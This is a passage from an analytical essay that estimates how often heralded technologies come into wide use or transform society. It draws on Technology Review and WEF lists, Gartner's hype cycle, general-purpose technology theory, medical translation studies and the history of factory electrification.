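The column is right that brain implants did not come into wide use, but it is wrong about their technical progress. Regalado (2001), in *TR 10*, describes scientists recording signals from about 90 neurons in an owl monkey's brain as she reached for buttons. The research had moved to people by 2012, when a paralyzed woman used a brain implant to steer a robotic arm and drink from a bottle. Still, almost no patients could get the technology outside a trial.

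### Natural-language processing, marked at four dates

Of the 2001 picks, natural-language processing, the use of computers to handle ordinary speech and writing, best shows how a pick's score depends on when it is scored. Technology Review's *Natural Language Processing* (2001) promised interfaces that would let people hold extended conversations with computers and eventually point and gesture at things as they talked. The article acknowledged that this was far off, and described one prototype that could talk only about the weather and another that could talk only about local movie schedules.

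| Scoring date | Why then? | What people could use | Fair grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rotman's five years | Dictation, phone menus and rough translation | Not yet |
| 2011 | The editors' "decade to come" | Apple's new assistant Siri, for simple requests | Partial |
| 2021 | The magazine's look back | Voice assistants, good translation and the first fluent text generators | Partial |
| 2026 | Twenty-five years on | Long spoken conversations on almost any subject, with a camera to show things | Realized, late |

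Anyone judging this in 2011, or by the editors' schedule, would have called it a disappointment. Funk checked about a decade after the lists appeared, which was too early to take today's chatbots into account.

The entry looks worse if we judge it by how the technology was supposed to work. It profiled Karen Jensen of Microsoft, whose group was building MindNet, a system that turned dictionary definitions into a web of linked concepts. From the definition of a motorist as "a person who drives a car", for example, MindNet would record that a motorist is a kind of person and that this person does the driving. It could then recognize that two differently worded requests for a meeting with John at 11 meant the same thing, because both matched the same structure in the web.

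Today's chatbots use neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, without being given a map of concepts taken from a dictionary. The editors correctly predicted that people would talk to computers, but they picked the wrong method, and an investor who backed it would have gained little.

The editors also returned to the goal four times, picking universal translation in 2004, Siri's underlying software in 2009, conversational interfaces in 2016 and the text generator GPT-3 in 2021. Anyone scoring all 250 picks has to decide whether to count the first pick and these four as five successes or as one that took a long time. Preventing the spread of cancer, a goal in the Japanese surveys, raised the same question of whether to count one failure or several.

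### Why picks flopped

Fábio Duarte of MIT wrote about the failures in an opinion piece for the magazine in January 2026. According to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban studies department, the piece grew out of a course Duarte taught with James Scott on why some breakthroughs failed and how to turn them around.

Duarte and Zhang's essay from the year before gives many examples. Phones don't have three-dimensional interfaces (picked in 2010). Doctors can't use nanotechnology to heal open wounds instantly at the scene of an accident (2007). Self-driving cars have made progress, but not because cars learned to communicate with each other (2015). Another pick, Timeline, the 2012 redesign of Facebook profiles, had a large but brief effect.

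The essay suggests that the editors might be too hopeful about drugs that have done well in early trials, too easily swayed by media excitement, or too fond of technologies that suit their own readers. It doesn't count flops by type, so these are only suggestions. The one about drugs would be fairly easy to test by comparing the medical picks with other drugs at the same stage of testing to see whether the picks failed more often.

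The essay's most useful proposal is to pair each pick with the goal it is meant to serve. In 2015 the magazine picked Project Loon, Google's plan to bring internet access to remote areas from high-altitude balloons. Google shut Loon down in 2021, but Starlink now serves remote areas by satellite, so the goal was met even though the project failed. If the editors had stated the goal separately, readers could have scored both.

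This would also make comparisons with existing methods easier. Duarte and Zhang support spending billions on a cure for malaria, but want people to weigh it against the lives mosquito nets could save now.

However, giving forecasters credit for goals that people met by other means could excuse failed picks. Nearly every failed invention serves some purpose that people later achieve in another way, so a forecaster who got credit for all of them would rarely be marked wrong. A fair scorer would report results for the goal and the technology separately and never add them together.

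Duarte and Zhang think the magazine should keep choosing bold technologies that may well fail. That is sensible advice for editors, though it will keep their success rate low.

### Are the editors predicting or reporting?

A magazine can improve its record by naming technologies that already exist. SF Magazine's *world changing technologies in 2021* (2021) observes that eight of that year's ten picks already existed, including messenger RNA vaccines, and calls the list "more explanation than prognostication". The magazine gave expected dates for only two picks, lithium-metal batteries for electric vehicles (four years) and data trusts, which would manage people's data on their behalf (two to three years).

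Ordinary electric cars were not running on lithium-metal batteries by 2025, and data trusts are still rare. Two cases can't establish a rate, but the magazine's only dated predictions that year were the ones that missed.

The 2021 list included digital contact tracing, which used phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. According to the 3M column, the technology had already failed to achieve its goals, partly because people didn't trust the apps.

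The later picks therefore can't simply be pooled with those of 2001 to calculate one success rate. If eight of ten technologies already exist outside the laboratory when the editors name them, an arrival rate of at least 80% is guaranteed. The test for those eight is whether they spread further and what effect they have, while a technology that exists only in a laboratory may not arrive.

Reporting is still useful. In January 2021, many readers would have learned something from an article about messenger RNA, and few could have said how important it would be outside the pandemic. But such reporting requires recognizing an important technology early in its spread, which is a different skill from foreseeing one that doesn't exist yet.

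### The World Economic Forum's lists

The World Economic Forum has published its own annual list of ten technologies since 2012. In 2021, experts convened by the Forum and the magazine Scientific American chose the technologies, looking for major social, economic and environmental effects.

The 2013 list named 3-D printing, remote sensing, self-healing materials, nanoscale drug delivery, organic electronics and solar cells, energy-efficient water purification, products made from carbon dioxide, nutrition designed at the molecular level, electric vehicles that charge wirelessly as they drive, and fourth-generation nuclear reactors.

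Thirteen years later, 3-D printing and remote sensing are clearly in wide use. On a generous reading, so are two others. Messenger RNA vaccines enter cells inside nanoscale particles of fat, though the Forum's experts had hoped for drugs that would go precisely to diseased cells. Many phone screens use organic materials that emit light, but organic solar cells are still uncommon. So two to four of the ten picks, or 20% to 40%, came into wide use.

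The Forum reviewed some of its own picks for the list's tenth edition. Keenan and Whiting (2021), in *Emerging technologies*, chose one pick from each of the first nine lists and asked an expert in the field how it was doing, but they gave no score. Wearable electronics (2014) had become ubiquitous as smartwatches and health trackers. Vaccines made from DNA or RNA (2017) had reached the public within about three years, helped by a pandemic. Self-healing asphalt and car paint (2013) were becoming a reality, but self-healing concrete was harder, partly because of the construction industry's standards. Large-scale production of chemicals by engineered microbes (2016) was still too expensive.

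The Forum chose which nine of its ninety picks to revisit, so those nine don't show how the other 81 turned out. Most of the experts also had a stake in the technology they assessed. Feng Zhang, who helped invent the gene-editing tool CRISPR, assessed genetic engineering, and the chief executive of a personalized medicine company assessed personalized medicine. Nearly a decade after the Forum first listed personalized medicine, that chief executive expected the right drug to reach the right patient at the right dose within five to ten years.

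Not all the experts were too optimistic. Sophia Velastegui of Microsoft, who assessed conversational AI, expected it to become a bigger part of work and life over five to ten years. She thought this would first require cheaper mobile devices, 5G networks, better cloud computing and a web of connected sensors. ChatGPT appeared about a year after her forecast and spread quickly over ordinary internet connections. Velastegui was right that conversational AI would be used more, but this happened faster than she expected, and she put too much weight on networks and sensors.

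### Gartner's hype cycle

Since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published a yearly chart that places emerging technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations rise to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", collapse into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and recover along a "Slope of Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity". Gartner defines the plateau as the stage when an innovation goes mainstream. It says innovations often take three to five years to complete the curve, though some "fall off along the way".

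Gartner's curve tracks expectations, so a technology's position on it is a poor guide to how many people use it. Gartner (2024) put generative AI past the peak of expectations while its use was still growing quickly.

In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a review of how Gartner's old Hype Cycle charts had turned out, found none, and wrote one. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "Not that well." The opening of his review, carried by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), goes back to the first chart. Object-oriented programming had become so common that nobody remarked on it, while emergent computing had disappeared from view. Speech recognition had looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

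Mullany counted more than 200 different technologies across the charts. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3-D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve more or less as Gartner's model implies. More than 50 appeared in only one year.

These counts don't show what share of the technologies came into wide use. A technology can disappear from the chart because it failed, because Gartner renamed it or folded it into a larger category, or because it became too ordinary to call emerging. Someone would have to trace each of the 50 to find out which. A technology can also become very widely used without following the curve.

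The same caution applies to The Economist's 2024 analysis, which found that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle to widespread adoption, according to the Wikipedia article *Gartner hype cycle*. This doesn't mean that the other four-fifths fail, because The Economist also noted that plenty of technologies spread without a slump. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that do slump never recover.

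If both estimates cover the same technologies, the fifth of all technologies that recovered from the trough were four-tenths of those that entered it, so about half of all technologies entered it. The other half either spread smoothly or never caught on, so the share that reached wide use could be anywhere from 20%, if none of that half caught on, to 70%, if all of it did.

The firmest conclusion from these counts is that a slump doesn't mean a recovery is coming. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that promoters of failing technologies use the curve to argue that success must follow disappointment. He quotes Mullany's view that the typical technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that people believe in the cycle because they remember the technologies that survived and remember old predictions as better than they were.

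The smartphone complicates any count of Gartner's successes. Gartner added it to the chart in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment, and Gerard points out that it had apparently never passed through the peak. Someone who checks only whether the charted technologies became widely used would count it as a hit, even though it was well on its way to wide use when Gartner added it.

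## What counts as transforming society, and how few technologies did

Fingerprint sensors and smartphones both came into wide use, but few people would say that the fingerprint sensor transformed society. Deciding which technologies did requires a threshold, and writers on technology have used at least three:

- Wide use with measurable effects. Many people or firms use the technology, and someone can measure a result, such as lower costs, longer lives or large sales. Jeffrey Funk's test of a $10 billion market belongs here, as do medical studies that check whether doctors use a new drug widely.
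- A general-purpose technology. Economists who study long-run growth use this term for a technology that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.
- Change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy chose this threshold when it defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as one of those revolutions.

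Ibuprofen meets only the lowest threshold. Electricity also meets the middle one, and farming meets all three.

### How many general-purpose technologies are there?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in a paper first published in 1992. To qualify, a technology must spread to most sectors, keep improving, and make inventors in those sectors more productive. The last criterion excludes products that are merely popular. A better computer chip, for example, lets a camera company design a better camera, and sales of cameras and thousands of other products help pay for the next chip.

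In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey expand the criteria to six. Among other things, they require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, and they expect it to start out crude, often with few uses. A technology can also fall short because it never becomes efficient enough to spread. They give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which otherwise have many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology.

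In a 2005 book, the same three economists counted 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history. Ten, from the domestication of plants to printing, came before the Industrial Revolution. The other 14 are the factory system, the steam engine, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

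Other economists work with a much shorter list. Bresnahan (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies*, treats steam, electricity and computers as the classical cases.

Mokyr (2006), in *Economic Transformations*, a review of the 2005 book, asks why the long list includes ships but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine. Mokyr also doubts whether "factory production" is specific enough to call a technique. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that an earlier version of the list already had more separate revolutions than history could contain. They suggested that some entries were parts of deeper breakthroughs.

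That suggestion could cut the modern part of the list from 14 entries to seven by grouping related technologies. Steam engines drove the railways and the iron steamships, and internal combustion engines drove motor vehicles and the first airplanes. Mass production and lean production are both ways of running a factory, and the Internet connects computers.

Either number sets a rough limit on how well any list of forecasts could do. Fourteen general-purpose technologies since about 1770 is about two every 33 years, the period Kahn and Wiener covered, and seven is about one. Even a perfect forecaster with a hundred guesses could therefore have named only one or two new ones. A list can beat this limit by including technologies that are already spreading, or by naming several parts of the same one. But most of their hundred forecasts were bound to miss this threshold, however good the forecasters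 were.

### Labels given in hindsight

Nobody could have applied this threshold on the day a technology appeared. Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that the date of the change is debatable. Computers and the Internet changed society more than people expected.

Biotechnology and nanotechnology, by contrast, showed their potential early. Yet Bekar and colleagues still describe both as "emerging", more than a decade after adding them to the list. So even this list of history's great technologies includes forecasts that could turn out to be wrong.

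Hindsight can also make a technology look more necessary than it was, because people forget the alternatives. In a 1964 book, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much more the United States would have spent moving freight in 1890 if it had never had railways and had relied on rivers, canals and wagons. The extra cost came to less than 5% of national output, or roughly a year's growth at the time. Economists call this kind of estimate a social saving, and Crafts's *Social savings as a measure of the contribution of a new technology* examines its use for judging how much a technology added to growth.

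Fogel's critics replied that his calculation leaves out too much. Canals and wagons might have become more expensive if they had carried the extra traffic. Cheap transport also let factories sell to distant customers and grow. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later studied how railways affected manufacturing and estimated a much larger gain than earlier studies had.

The dispute matters here because railways are one of the 24. If Fogel was right, canals and wagons were fairly close substitutes for railways, and a general-purpose technology isn't supposed to have close substitutes. If the critics are right, the case for including railways is much stronger.

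#### Field's objections

Alexander Field, another economic historian, doubts that the category is useful at all. In a 2011 critique quoted by Bekar and colleagues, he contrasts the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably did a great deal for productivity, with the felt-tip pen, which has many purposes and did very little. He also asks whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to share a label, and accuses the theorists of getting their history wrong. In his view, the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible, whereas inventors had been developing the dynamo for decades.

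Bekar and colleagues answer that the felt-tip pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes. They say electricity is a growing body of knowledge about generating and distributing power, so no single machine was the decisive invention. They accept that the boundary is blurred, but point out that economists find it useful to talk about monopolies and oligopolies even though real industries vary continuously.

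These are good answers about the pen and the turbine, but they don't settle the case of the cotton gin. Bekar and colleagues admit that other technologies can have effects as large as those of a general-purpose technology. This isn't a problem for their purpose, which is to define a category for building models of growth. But it is a serious gap for anyone counting transformations, because a tally of general-purpose technologies leaves out narrow inventions that changed a great deal.

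The tally may also include technologies that changed less than the label suggests. Bekar and colleagues count lasers, which are used everywhere from astronomy to shops and hospitals but never disrupted the wider economy. They think lasers caused no such disruption because they fitted easily into the way firms already worked. Other economists, such as Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, require a lasting effect on the whole economy, which would presumably exclude lasers.

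Even electricity doesn't pass every economic test. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. The gains varied widely between countries. Bekar and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't predict a boost. In simulations of an economy with several general-purpose technologies at different stages, the effects of one usually cancel out those of another in the national figures. Without new technologies, though, growth slows and eventually stops.

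This defense is reasonable, but it makes the label hard to check. National statistics can't rule a technology out, and according to Bekar and colleagues, patents can't either. Moser and Nicholas found that later patents citing electricity patents came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical patents, and concluded that electricity didn't fit the usual definition. Bekar and colleagues object that inventors who patented radios or household machines had no reason to cite electricity as a condition for their inventions, and that nearly all activities in a rich country use it.

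They are surely right about electricity. However, they also argue that evidence can prove that something is a general-purpose technology but can almost never prove that it isn't. If it is much easier to add a technology to the list than to remove one, the list will tend to grow, so it seems safer to treat 24 as a high estimate of the technologies that belong in the category, though the category leaves out the cotton gin.

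### What became of 101 medical promises

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) recorded where failures dropped out, whereas most studies of old forecasts only compare the predictions with the outcomes. It identified 101 articles from 1979 to 1983, in six leading journals including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease, and checked how far each finding had got by October 2002.

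| Stage reached | Findings | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in a leading journal | 101 | 100% | – |
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favorable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| In licensed use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| In extensive use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Most of the findings, 74 of the 101, dropped out at the beginning because they had no published randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. More time would probably not have helped many of them, since a finding that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later.

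The fall from 19 favorable trials to five licensed treatments is more surprising. One possible reason is that some of the favorable results were wrong. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives an example in which only one treatment works for every ten that don't, and each trial is so small that it has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. In 1,100 such trials, 100 would test a treatment that works, and 20 of those would detect the effect. The other 1,000 would test treatments that don't work, and about 50 of those treatments would look effective by chance. Only 20 of the about 70 favorable results would be real.

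The low overall rate could mean that good ideas went to waste or that scientists promised too much. Ioannidis's *Materializing research promises* suggests the second, that basic science had often been "immature in its claims". There is also some evidence for waste. Ioannidis notes that in a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals, those that went on to human testing had worked no better in animals than those that didn't.

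Money and commercial interest also affected which findings moved forward. Findings reached human testing about eight times faster when one of the original authors worked in industry, although the true figure could be from three to 19 times. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have been involved in the findings that were easiest to turn into a product.

The one extensive success was ACE inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart failure. More of the findings have led to treatments since 2002. Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, points to later approvals of rotavirus vaccines and of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness. By this count, at least seven of the 101 findings led to licensed treatments, and at least two of those came into wide use. Lovell-Badge had a reason to want a higher figure, since he was writing for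 a group that defends animal research, but drug approvals are easy to verify.

Opponents of animal research had claimed that only 0.004% of animal experiments directly benefit human health, the figure in Lovell-Badge's title. They chose the denominator carelessly, dividing the single success by all 25,190 articles that the researchers screened. The researchers never followed up 25,089 of those articles, so nobody knows how many of them led to treatments. The search also missed some important work, including articles on cloning growth hormone that led to successful therapies.

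One or two of the 101 promises therefore met the threshold of wide use with measurable effects, and none became a general-purpose technology. With so few successes, the long-run rate for findings like these could plausibly be from almost zero to about 7%. That rate applies to new laboratory discoveries. Of the 27 that had reached a randomized trial by 2002, one or two (4% to 7%) came into wide use.

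### Several hits, one transformation

Kahn and Wiener's list included technologies much further along, such as computers and lasers, which already existed in 1967. The table shows how the four best-rated forecasts, as Muehlhauser gives them, grade at each threshold. The grades are judgments based on the definitions above.

| Forecast | Wide use with measurable effects | General-purpose technology | Scale of the industrial revolution |
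|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication | Yes | Yes, with computers and the Internet | Only if the "information age" counts |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Yes | Yes | Only if the "information age" counts |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Yes | No | No |
| Many uses for lasers | Yes | Disputed | No |

The four forecasts mostly describe parts of one transformation, the spread of digital computing and communication, though counting them separately would give two or three general-purpose technologies. Kahn and Wiener's full wording for the communication forecast adds "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", so it mentions the subjects of two other forecasts in the table. Lasers send data through the optical fibers that connect businesses' computers around the world, and satellite television is now digital. Lasers might count as a second transformation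 because they also have uses outside computing and communication, such as surgery and welding.

Further down the list, the fax machines, real-time banking and pocket phones that John Kay credited Kahn and Wiener with predicting also belong to the digital transformation. At Albright's 80% success rate, ten to 25 computing and communication forecasts would have produced eight to 20 of the list's 45 or so hits, and nearly all of those eight to 20 could be parts of a single change.

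Economic historians merge technologies in much the same way, for convenience as well as on principle. David and Wright thought the assembly line, automated materials handling, and continuous chemical processing, which spread through American factories alongside electric power in the 1920s, might each qualify as a kind of general-purpose technology. But they grouped all three under electrification, partly for brevity.

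Whether to merge them depends on the question. An investor in 1967 who picked one item at random had perhaps an 8% to 20% chance of backing some part of the digital transformation. That number is useful to an investor, who could profit from a part as well as the whole. But a historian who asks how many separate transformations the list included would count one, or two with lasers. A generous judge might add biotechnology, also on the list, as a third. Counting items makes transformations look common, when many of the items were parts of one very large transformation.

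The overlap also makes the evidence weaker than a sample of a hundred suggests. If computing had stalled in 1970, many of Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts would have failed together, so their high score in that field is closer to one correct prediction about computing than to a dozen independent successes.

### What range the evidence allows

The best evidence on how often technologies reach wide use with measurable effects comes from the annual breakthrough lists and the medical study. Success rates for the lists ranged from 10% on Funk's market test to about 50% for Technology Review's 2001 picks, counting those that came into wide use, though some of these may have had little effect. A range of 10% to 40% seems fair for technologies that editors and experts choose for such lists. For promising laboratory findings, the rate is more like 1% or 2%. Much of this gap is probably due to the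 stage at which technologies are chosen, since editors often pick things that already work.

About 1% to 3% of heralded technologies became general-purpose technologies, if each transformation counts once. This estimate comes mainly from Kahn and Wiener's list. The historical limit of one or two new general-purpose technologies in 33 years suggests a similar figure, but the two estimates aren't independent because both rely on economists' judgments about which technologies qualify. If only the classical list of steam, electricity and computers counted, Kahn and Wiener would have one success, the computer, which was already in use when they wrote.

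There is hardly any evidence for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kahn and Wiener's score is zero, unless digital technology qualifies. Bresnahan ranks the information age with the industrial revolutions among the great economic transformations, which would raise the score to 1%. The argument against counting it is that digital technology hasn't clearly lifted economic growth to a new level. Bekar and colleagues point out that information technology was changing a great deal in the late 1980s while growth in output and productivity hardly changed.

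It also isn't clear that a single technology can reach this threshold. According to Mokyr, the 2005 book itself says that general-purpose technologies were not the driving force behind the Industrial Revolution. It links only one of them, steam power, to the period from 1760 to 1830, and calls it a relatively minor factor. If that is right, even the steam engine would fail this test on its own, and listing technologies one by one is a poor way to look for the next such revolution.

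We have no list of forecasts to score from before the agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Farming began thousands of years before writing. The classical economists lived through the Industrial Revolution, and several of them reasoned that diminishing returns would eventually stop growth. The technologies on the lists we do have produced at most one revolution of this kind.

Zero successes in a hundred independent forecasts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were far from independent. The evidence is therefore too weak to distinguish a rate of one in fifty from one in a thousand. Adding Technology Review's 250 picks wouldn't help much, because most are too recent to have changed society on this scale, even if they eventually will.

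## The lag between a working technology and a changed society

American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Twenty-five years later, motors supplied roughly a quarter of the power that drove factory machinery and had done little for manufacturing productivity. The big gains came in the 1920s. Technology Review's oldest picks have had about 25 years so far.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for growth. David used "dynamo", a word for an electric generator, to mean the whole system of generators and motors.

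### How American factories switched to electricity

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes electrification on the factory floor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. One breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

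At first, owners put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. Group drive, as this was called, let a manager shut down one department while the others kept working. It typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

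Unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor, made a much bigger difference. Owners could now arrange machines in the order the work was done. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry materials anywhere in the building, the roof could be lighter, and the factory could spread out on one floor. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, summarized reports from factories whose output had risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures may overstate the typical gain, since Crocker had co-founded a motor company, and satisfied owners were probably the most likely to report.

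The table combines Devine's figures with those of David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1909 | About 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Electric motors went from a quarter of American factory power to half between 1909 and 1919, but productivity hardly grew in that decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used, grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. David's 1990 article linked about half of this acceleration to the growing capacity of the motors that drove tools and machinery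 on the factory floor.

#### Why the gains took so long

Owners had good reason to wait, because the old factories still worked and replacing them early seldom paid. Many owners instead added motors to their existing equipment, which increased their capital without changing how they worked. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. Motors can't explain all of the fall, because they were rare for its first twenty years.

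The switch to electric factories also required suitable machines, cheaper electricity and experienced designers. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. The real price of electricity fell by just 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as utilities built large power stations. Few engineers and architects knew how to design an electric factory before they had built some.

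Devine finds that by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, as it did about twenty years later. David calls such foresight "technological presbyopia", meaning that enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. It would explain why many forecasters in earlier sections named the right technology but the wrong date.

Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that American industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers another reason to reorganize their factories. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to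 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. In Japan, growth roughly doubled to 4.3% a year in the 1920s. The gains from electrification therefore varied widely, depending on other conditions in each country.

### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Electric motors are one case, which economists chose because it was striking. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

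Comin and Hobijn estimated the date of first use in each country from the shape of the growth in use, rather than looking it up. Growth tends to bend more sharply soon after a technology arrives. Comin and Mestieri explain in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) that every country follows roughly the same curve for a given technology, but the curve may be shifted sideways or up and down. If tractor use in one country follows the path that a neighbor's took thirty years earlier, its adoption lag is thirty years longer. If the two curves start together but one runs at half the height, the lags are equal and one country uses tractors half as much.

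The 45 years therefore end when a country starts using a technology, which may be long before most of its people or firms have it. The figure also averages over rich and poor countries. It is a poor guide to how long any one technology will take, because the lags vary widely. In an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported an average lag of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, while differences between countries explained only 18%.

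Newer technologies have spread sooner. Comin and Hobijn found that lags shrank throughout the two centuries, so the trend began well before computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones. It found an average lag of 41 years, which also declined over time. However, developing economies used the technologies only about half as intensively as advanced economies did. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

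Some of the apparent acceleration could come from measuring recent technologies too early. A twenty-year-old technology can't yet show a forty-year lag, so its average leaves out the countries that will adopt it late. But this can't easily explain why technologies from the early twentieth century spread faster than those from the early nineteenth, since both have had plenty of time to spread.

A bigger limitation for estimating a base rate is that Comin and Hobijn studied major technologies that had already succeeded, such as electricity and steelmaking processes. Their results help estimate how long a successful technology takes to reach a country, but not how likely a new technology is to succeed.

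### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. By David's figures, total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, while companies were installing computers in their offices.

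David sorts the explanations into three kinds: the statistics may have missed real gains, enthusiasts may have oversold computers, or the change may have needed more time. He thinks all three are partly right, but bad statistics alone don't explain much. For example, the economy's shift toward services, whose output is hard to measure, accounted for only about 12% of the slowdown in labor productivity.

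David favors the explanation that computers needed more time. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, the economy was about as far along in adopting computers as American factories had been in adopting electricity at the start of the century. David also notes that, as a matter of algebra, a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed half of its eventual spread.

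#### The J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains more precisely why measured productivity can stall while a general-purpose technology spreads. A company that buys computers also has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and work out what to sell. These investments are expensive and can be valuable for years, but the national accounts mostly don't count them as investment. While companies are making them, productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the new procedures help produce goods that the statistics do count, and productivity growth looks better than it is.

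In a made-up example, a company uses inputs worth 100 a year to make goods worth 100. For four years it diverts a tenth of its effort to developing new procedures, which are worth 10 for each year of work. When it returns to making goods full time, the procedures act as an extra input worth 10 a year, and the company makes goods worth 121.

| Stage | Goods made | Procedures developed | Inputs counted | Uncounted input | Measured productivity | True productivity |
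|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Developing | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Using | 121 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.21 | 1.10 |

True productivity is everything the company produced divided by everything it used. It stays level and then rises by 10%. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 34%. On a graph, the error (measured minus true productivity) dips below zero and then climbs above it, a bit like the letter J. Once the company stops developing new procedures, measured and true productivity grow at the same rate again.

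Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate these hidden investments from companies' stock market values. If a company's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat the difference as the value of things like training and procedures. With this adjustment, they put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software had the largest effect. The effect of AI investment was still small then, but growing.

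The method relies on investors correctly valuing what companies own. In a stock market bubble, it would count some of the investors' excitement as capital, which makes it less reliable for judging whether a technology deserves that excitement.

The J-curve also explains only part of the recent slowdown in productivity growth. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s and then faded. Syverson (2022), in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021. Adjusting the American figures for the J-curve adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004. The adjustment also raises growth before the slowdown, because the official productivity level was already about 10% below the adjusted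 level by then.

The gains from computers eventually appeared in the productivity statistics, but the faster growth lasted roughly a decade. Someone who judged computers by productivity in 1987, 2004 and 2021 could have reached a different conclusion each time.

### What a lag does to a base rate

In 1903, twenty years after their first use in factories, electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power and had no visible effect on productivity. A fair assessment that year would have been that the technology had arrived but was neither widely used nor transformative. It was in wide use by 1919, and by 1933 an assessment that took in the 1920s could have called it transformative.

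The success rate of a whole list of technologies can also depend on when it is measured. Suppose that five of a hundred heralded technologies will eventually transform society. One does so within 20 years, two more by year 35, and the last two by year 50. The success rate would be 1% at 20 years, 3% at 35 and 5% at 50.

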